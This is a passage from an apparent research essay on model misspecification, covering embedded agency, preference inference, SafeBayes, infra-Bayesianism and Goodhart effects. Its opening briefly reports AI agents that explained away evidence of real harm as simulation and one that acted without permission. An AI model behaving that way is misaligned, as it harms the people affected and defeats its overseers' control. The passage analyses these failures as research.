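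None of these errors is misspecification in the strict sense, because the agents could represent the truth. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when they saw it in isolation, Opus 4.7 could explain why it lacked permission, and the research model considered the correct answer at length before rejecting it. A long record full of references to a simulation may make an agent less likely to consider the truth, as if the agent could no longer represent it. But Mythos 5 could still represent the truth, because it began acknowledging real harm again after its record was condensed.

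These agents spent hours gathering evidence that should have corrected their false belief, but they mostly explained it away. Anthropic had more success when it changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every replay, the model then ended the task within four turns of losing its target. When the replay began later, after the model had started to debate whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

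## The argument that every model must be wrong

The agents in those incidents were able to represent the truth. According to a more general argument, no agent acting in the real world can represent all of it, so every such agent has a misspecified model. An agent is smaller than the world that contains it, and that world includes other learners, who may behave in ways the agent cannot consider. Watching people does not reveal what they want, and collecting more data does not repair a wrong model. Each of these claims is supported by a proof or an experiment, but they allow models to be more useful than the argument suggests.

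### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game on a screen, acts on it through a controller, and is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it. A complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

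Standard theory mostly describes agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is in effect larger than any environment it considers.

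An agent like Emmy cannot count on the true model being among her candidates, but Bayes' rule still gives her some protection. A learner's log loss is the sum, over all its observations, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A Bayesian learner's log loss never exceeds that of any candidate by more than ln(1/p), where p is the probability it first gave that candidate. The log loss of the bettor who can consider only 20% and 60% heads will therefore never be more than 0.69 above that of the 60% candidate. But after 1,000 flips, that candidate's log loss is about 46 above that of a forecaster who knows the true figure of 45%, and the bettor has lost about 100 units.

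Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The posterior may swing back and forth forever, events the agent gives a 70% chance may not happen 70% of the time, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly off. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

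They also point out a weakness in the argument from size. A short description can generate a huge world, so a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions. The truth would then be in its model class, and the agent would lack only the computing power to work out what follows. Chess is similar, because a few pages of rules determine the best move in every position, but players usually can't work it out.

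A small model is therefore not necessarily misspecified in the strict sense. The practical difficulty remains, because Bayes' rule raises or lowers a candidate's probability according to how well it predicted the data, and an agent cannot apply the rule to a candidate whose predictions it cannot compute.

Real agents use coarser models, which represent objects such as tables and chairs instead of atoms. Such a model always leaves something out, but the argument from size does not show that it leaves out anything important. Uber's software could safely ignore the position of every atom in Tempe, but it also ignored the important possibility that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

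### Other learners

Some models are wrong because the world reacts to them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that a construction crew has not finished. If the crew sees the map and deliberately builds the road differently, no map can be right. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a milder everyday case, in which a recommendation system changes the habits it is meant to predict.

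In a game, each player's best move depends on what the others will do, which depends in turn on what they expect that player to do. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who start with a grain of truth and respond rationally to what they see will come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Such beliefs are hard to specify. Suppose two trading programs each consider only rivals that decide within one second. If working out the best response to all such rivals takes longer than a second, neither program is among the rivals the other considers. Raising the limit to an hour leaves the same problem if the best response then takes more than an hour. The difficulty arises even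 in a game with two players and two moves, so it does not come from the size of the world.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) solve this problem with a reflective oracle. In computation theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle cannot answer questions about machines that consult it, because a machine could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases. Agents that all consult the same reflective oracle can each assign a nonzero probability to what the others actually do.

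Later work extends the result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers a broad range of games and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach them through guesses that eventually stop changing, but it cannot determine when they have stopped. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats agents that are part of the universe they are modelling, as Emmy is, and still relies on oracles.

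These proofs refute the strongest version of the claim, since learners can include one another among their candidate models without contradiction. They give little reassurance about working systems, because the agents in this framework need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant note.

### Behaviour that fits opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. To make the system's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to split this behaviour into wants and planning.

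The case of Bob, the long-term smoker, shows why this fails. Suppose he smokes every day and tells his friends that he wants to stop. At least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | What Bob wants | How he plans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what he does (1 point for each thing he does, 0 for anything else) | Always picks what he wants most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid everything he does (−1 point for each thing he does, 0 for anything else) | Always picks what he wants least |
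| Indifferent | Nothing (0 points for everything) | Follows fixed habits |
| Ordinary judgement | Good health, among other things | Fairly sensibly, but addiction gets in the way |
| Ordinary judgement reversed | The opposite, including bad health | The same planner, but working against his wants |

All five predict everything Bob does, including what he tells his friends, so asking him does not show which is correct. If he is rational, he enjoys saying that he wants to stop, and if he is anti-rational, he hates saying it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is one line long, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

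A system that cannot rule any of these out cannot act safely on Bob's behalf. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the system might follow, some reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the system has to choose between two treatments and Bob could want either, it can do no better than toss a coin.

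Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones, but that does not help here. The formal version of this rule measures an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and halves its prior probability for each extra bit. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Bob's behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward function gives that behaviour. The first three explanations add hardly anything to this minimum. The first, for example, needs only a short instruction to reward Bob for whatever he does. The ordinary explanation must also specify how strong each of his biases is and where it applies. If this took only 50 bits more, the odds against it would be 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to 1.

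One objection is that the ordinary explanation might be the shortest description of Bob's behaviour, if his brain does combine wants with an imperfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not the shortest, but do not prove this. One reason they give is that it depends on choices that behaviour does not determine. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, people disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

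Even if the objection is right, the reversed explanation remains. It needs only two extra minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner, so its program is about as long as the ordinary one. Which of the two is slightly shorter depends on the programming language, so it isn't evidence about Bob. The proofs assume a reasonable language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

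This result does not show that every model of a person is wrong. The system's candidate models include the true one, so the model class is not misspecified in the strict sense, but no amount of behaviour can identify the true model. That requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

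In the maze experiments by Shah and colleagues, a system could infer people's rewards fairly well once it assumed they were close to rational. Language models may absorb people's shared assumptions from human writing, which would support Barnett's optimism. But a system that has absorbed a wrong assumption can still predict people perfectly, so it may never detect the mistake.

### Data that lead away from the best model

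The bettor with two candidates at least settles on the better one. A learner can do worse, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, where a posterior moved towards more and more complicated curves.

In their main experiment, an output depended on four input variables, each with a weight of 0.1, plus random noise. The learner had 50 or 100 variables to choose from. In one version its assumptions were correct. In the other, they used coin tosses to replace about half the points with ones where every input and the output were exactly zero, and doubled the variance of the noise on the rest. The average amount of noise was the same in both versions, but in the second the learner wrongly assumed the noise was equally strong everywhere.

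Standard Bayesian learning did very well with either 50 or 100 variables when its assumptions were correct. When an assumption was wrong, it included too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered when given far more data, but this took longer with 100 variables than with 50, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited variables.

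The zero points cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the right line. No single model in the class can predict tiny errors at zero and large ones elsewhere, but an average of many complicated models can. Those models nearly agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree everywhere else, so their combined forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This matches the true distribution, so the average has a lower log loss than the best single model. The posterior therefore favours the complicated models, even though they are worse at predicting the output.

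The remedy is to learn more slowly:

new probability of a model ∝ prior probability × (probability the model gave the data)^η

The learning rate η is 1 for ordinary Bayesian learning, and at 0 the learner ignores the data. The SafeBayes method tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and predicts every point from the earlier ones. It scores each model in the posterior separately and averages their losses, so models that do well only in combination get a bad score. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss, which was about 0.4 in one example.

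SafeBayes needed about twice as many points with the wrong assumption as with the correct one, which is reasonable when half of the points carry almost no information. With the correct assumption, it did slightly worse than ordinary learning. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the set-up to cause trouble.

Slower learning helps a learner find the best model it has, but it can't add a model the learner lacks. In a typical run, the bettor with two candidates becomes confident enough to bet on heads, and so starts losing money, after about 10 flips. If it gives each flip half the usual weight, the losses start after about 20.

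In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the remedies, Jewson (2026) shows that which model fits best depends on how fit is measured. KL divergence penalises a model without limit for giving a tiny probability to something that happened, so a single outlier can change which model fits best. Other measures limit this penalty. All of these measures, including KL divergence, lead to the same model if the class of models contains the true one, but to different models if it does not. Jewson adds that even very complex models can be misspecified.

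### Capable agents need accurate models

None of these results says how large the unavoidable errors are. A theorem from Google DeepMind limits some of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain place and then pressing a certain button. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out how its environment behaves. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

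|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, the agent could press a button 100 times and aim to get a green light either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. Repeating the choice with numbers other than 30 shows roughly how often the agent's choices imply that the light turns green.

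With δ = 0.1, the bound allows these errors:

| Subgoals the agent can handle (n) | Largest error for an event with a 50% chance | Largest error for an event with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10.5 percentage points | 0.67 points |
| 501 | 3.3 points | 0.21 points |
| 5,001 | 1.1 points | 0.07 points |

Errors in the recovered model therefore shrink as the agent becomes able to carry out longer plans. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

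The theorem also implies that an agent cannot be reliable at long tasks in a part of the world that it models badly. This is reassuring about systems with elaborate but mistaken plans, but it does not rule out accidents, which require no long plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action may need no model of its environment at all.

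The last column of the table is less reassuring. An agent that can handle 501 subgoals might treat a one-in-1,000 accident as impossible, since the permitted error is twice the true probability. Rare events make little difference to the agent's success rate, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn them.

The proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent can see completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that the agent sees only partly. An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the old one, because adapting requires knowing what causes what.

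Most importantly, the theorem concerns how the world works, not what people want. The agent is given its goals. An agent that is equally good at helping Bob stop smoking and at keeping him smoking must understand cigarettes and Bob's habits very well, but this ability does not determine which goal it should pursue. Greater capability could therefore correct many of an agent's errors about the world without correcting its errors about what people want.

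### Planning for the worst case

Another reply accepts that the agent cannot find the true model and changes what it tries to learn. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy proposed this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They start from the same point as Demski and Garrabrant, that a learner cannot fully describe a world more complex than itself. But it can still learn some of the world's properties. If every second digit in a sequence is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the learner can find, it can predict half the digits and make no prediction about the others.

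A model in this approach is a set of probability distributions for each action, with no probabilities attached to the members of the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the value of an action a under a model M as its average reward in the worst case:

value of a = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[ r(a, o) ]

Here M(a) is the set of distributions that M allows after action a, o is what the agent then observes, and r is the reward. An agent that knew M was true would choose the action with the highest value. An agent that didn't know this would have to learn which models are true as it acts.

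Suppose a bettor's model allows any chance of heads between 40% and 80%, and it can bet one unit at even odds on heads, on tails, or not at all. In the worst case, betting on heads loses an average of 0.2 units a flip and betting on tails loses 0.6. A bettor that chooses the option with the best worst case therefore does not bet. If the true chance of heads is 45%, this is better than betting on heads, even though the model does not single out 45%.

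The agent still has to assume that at least one model on its list is true, but this assumption is weaker than usual. It requires only that the real probabilities always lie within that model's set of probabilities. They can change within that set, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. This makes it easier to deal with other learners, because the agent no longer needs their exact strategies among its candidates. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that describes its own movements with fixed probabilities and the behaviour of people with sets of probabilities.

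Under this assumption, they prove that, for two kinds of problem, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the worst-case value of the best true model on its list. Any shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that agents built on the approach do better in the worst case than ordinary ones. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how an agent can merge many detailed situations into a few coarse ones and keep a guarantee about the detailed world, as an agent in Emmy's position needs to do.

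If the bettor's model allowed only probabilities of heads from 55% to 65%, the true probability would lie outside that range, and the bettor would bet on heads and lose money as before. Designers can make the assumption safe by widening the sets, but a model that allows every possibility provides almost no guarantees. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, a bettor whose only model was the range from 40% to 80% would pass up an average gain of 0.4 units a flip. Adding a narrower model, from 65% to 75%, would let the bettor learn to bet.

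Appel and Kosoy also assume that the agent knows the reward function. Infra-Bayesianism therefore answers the argument from size and partly addresses the problem of other learners, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### Telling harmless errors from dangerous ones

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws on mathematical results about optimising a measure that differs from the real goal to discuss when an unavoidable error in an objective becomes dangerous. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme real gains, optimising harder keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, optimising harder eventually stops helping and can then do harm.

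The same logic applies to an agent's estimates of its plans. If no estimate is wrong by more than 10 points, the plan with the highest estimate is at most 20 points worse than the best one, however many plans the agent compares. If one plan in a million has an estimate 1,000 points too high, an agent that compares a few million plans will probably choose such a plan.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It says nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will turn harmful, because this would require a formula for the real goal, and so it calls for a limit on optimisation. But the mathematical results hold for particular families of distributions, and the claim that large errors are common rests on argument rather than measurement. For errors about the world, researchers can measure how common large errors are by comparing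 a system's predictions with what happened.

Researchers could measure whether the gap between the predicted and real results of a system's chosen plans shrinks as systems improve, and whether it grows when the same system runs a larger search. In Jia and colleagues' robot tests, a larger search with one of the world models improved nearly every predicted result but did not solve more tasks. If each new generation of systems gained more from the extra search, the errors would look harmless.

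Under the theorem by Richens and colleagues, a model's average error can fall while the model stays wrong about rare events. Developers would therefore need to test rare, serious situations separately, as Uber did when it ran its new software on the Tempe crash. The errors would be dangerous if accuracy on such cases lagged further behind as general ability rose.

Researchers can also check whether a system's errors are as large as it expects. Grünwald and van Ommen divided the size of a learner's real errors by the size it expected, so a ratio above 1 means overconfidence. A ratio that stays well above 1 as data accumulate suggests that the model class lacks something important. An agent with a rough estimate of its own error can ask for help or plan for the worst case. A learner can also rerun its analysis with slightly different assumptions, which Jewson describes as the traditional check.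 If a small change reverses the decision, it depends on exactly how the model is wrong.

Models of what people want are much harder to test, because behaviour fits too many explanations. Researchers would have to use cases where they know the answer independently, such as simulated people or puzzles like the one about Linda, and check whether systems that predict people better also infer their wishes better. Hong and colleagues' proportional bound suggests that prediction and inference should improve together. But in the mazes, the system with no starting assumption was better at predicting people's moves and far worse at inferring their rewards. If larger systems showed the same pattern, greater ability would not make their errors about people harmless.
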